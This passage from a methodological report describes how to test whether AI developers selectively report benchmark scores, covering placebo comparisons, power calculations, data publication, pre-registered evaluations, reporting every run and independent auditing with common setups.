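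Existing scores suggest that such gaps can be large. According to *Rufus-Air* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B scores 58.29 on the Multi-challenge benchmark in NVIDIA's report but 45.34 on the benchmark owner's leaderboard. NVIDIA had no obvious reason to inflate another company's score.

The placebo needs scores from developers who reran their rivals' models, as in 8 of the 40 reports that Türkoğlu examined. A score copied from a rival's own announcement won't work because it is just another first-party score. The comparison is also biased, because developers know their own models better and have little reason to find the best setup for a competitor's. Some excess would therefore remain even without selective reporting, so a small excess would be stronger evidence against selective reporting than a large one would be for it.

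### Step 7: Calculate power

The persistence check on the solar data might have had only two or three suitable papers. It is better to discover such a shortage before paying for new runs.

If SPAR's interval treats its 194 pairs as independent, the gaps have a standard deviation of about 10.8 points. Matching the setups should reduce that spread. The table shows how many independent pairs would give an 80% chance of detecting an average gap of a given size. The last column gives the smallest average gap that a study of 12 developers could detect, however many pairs it collected, assuming that gaps from the same developer have a correlation of 0.2.

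| Standard deviation of the gaps | Pairs needed for 5 points | For 2 points | For 1 point | Smallest detectable gap with 12 developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10.8 points | 37 | 229 | 915 | 3.9 points |
| 6 points | 12 | 71 | 283 | 2.2 points |
| 4 points | 6 | 32 | 126 | 1.4 points |

The limit in the last column exists because 12 developers may not be typical of all developers. It does not apply to a study of only those 12, where more pairs always improve the estimate.

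Matching the setups would therefore help more than collecting extra pairs. The smallest gap that a test on the 180 existing combinations could detect is about 2.3 points if the combinations are independent, but about 4.4 points if they come from 12 developers with this correlation. Both limits are well above the 1.1-point gap in Epoch AI's data.

New runs are expensive. *GardenBench* puts the cost of running the Holistic Agentic Leaderboard once, with nine models on nine benchmarks, at $40,000, or about $500 per pair of model and benchmark. At that price, testing 229 scores in two setups would cost roughly $230,000, not counting repeated runs.

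A result near zero should be reported with a confidence interval. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) notes, in discussing leaked test questions, that a small gap with a wide interval shows only that the audit was too imprecise to settle the question. The analyst should state before running the test how narrow the interval must be for a near-zero result to count as evidence of honest reporting.

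### Step 8: Publish the data

Like Nguyen and Müsgens, the analyst should publish the data and code, including every pair, its sources, the coded setups and the reasons for each exclusion. The analyst should also publish the analysis plan before the first run, because choosing among outlier rules after seeing the gaps would itself be selective reporting.

Every Eval Ever is a suitable place for the results because nobody can silently change a record once the database has accepted it. Individual answers would be the most useful part because they allow re-scoring, but for benchmarks with secret questions, publishing the answers could leak the test into the training data of future models.

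Even a perfect version of this study would cover only scores that developers chose to publish. Detecting omitted results requires the separate test based on predicted scores.

### Registering evaluations in advance

Developers could also make selective reporting harder, for example by registering a list of benchmarks, the setup for each and the number of runs before testing the final model. Reuel and colleagues mention a proposed protocol for this, PREP-Eval. Their cards have a field for a link to a registered plan, but it is empty for all 635 benchmarks.

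Developers run benchmarks throughout training, so by the time they register a plan, they may already know which results will look good. A developer could avoid this by publishing the list of benchmarks for its next model when it releases the current one. It could still add or drop benchmarks later, but would have to explain each change. The list might reveal the company's plans, though, and some of the benchmarks would be out of date by the next launch.

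### Reporting every run

A developer that has already run a test ten times can report the average and spread with almost no extra work. A workable reporting rule could cover the finished model and any variants the developer considered releasing. Reporting every score from training would be excessive, since unfinished versions of a model can produce thousands of results.

Türkoğlu proposes that developers rerun comparison models under one setup and state which scores they copied. *Rufus-Air* already names the source of every publicly reported score in its main table. These labels need no computing power, but Türkoğlu acknowledges a similar drawback with labeling claims about new techniques, because a claim marked as untested looks weaker than an unmarked one. A developer that reports the average of ten runs will likewise look worse than a competitor that reports its best run. Such rules are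 more likely to work if a leaderboard or conference imposes them on everyone. Türkoğlu has no evidence yet that the proposed rules would improve reports.

### Using a common setup

Testing every model with the same setup prevents developers from choosing prompts and tools for their own models, but it can also hide real strengths. ARC Prize publishes scores from two setups for this reason. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* proposes doing the same for benchmark scores in general, with an outside auditor running both the company's setup and a standard one and publishing both scores when the model launches. That would supply R and T for every audited score, so a paired study would no longer need its own runs.

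The auditors would need funding. *GardenBench* cites an estimate that the cost of benchmarking leading models rises by a factor of 3 to 18 each year. The proposal favours non-profit auditors funded by companies, governments and donors. No auditor would depend on a single funder or give companies seats on its board. Conflicts of interest are a real concern, as The Decoder reports that OpenAI secretly funded the development of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's mathematics benchmark.

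Auditors would also need access before launch, which could delay a release or leak information about it. If they had only a few days, they might publish scores that are too low because of the same server and software problems that affect outsiders now. Developers would need a chance to report such faults, and the auditor would have to publish both the original and corrected scores. Otherwise, companies could keep asking for reruns until they got a score they liked.
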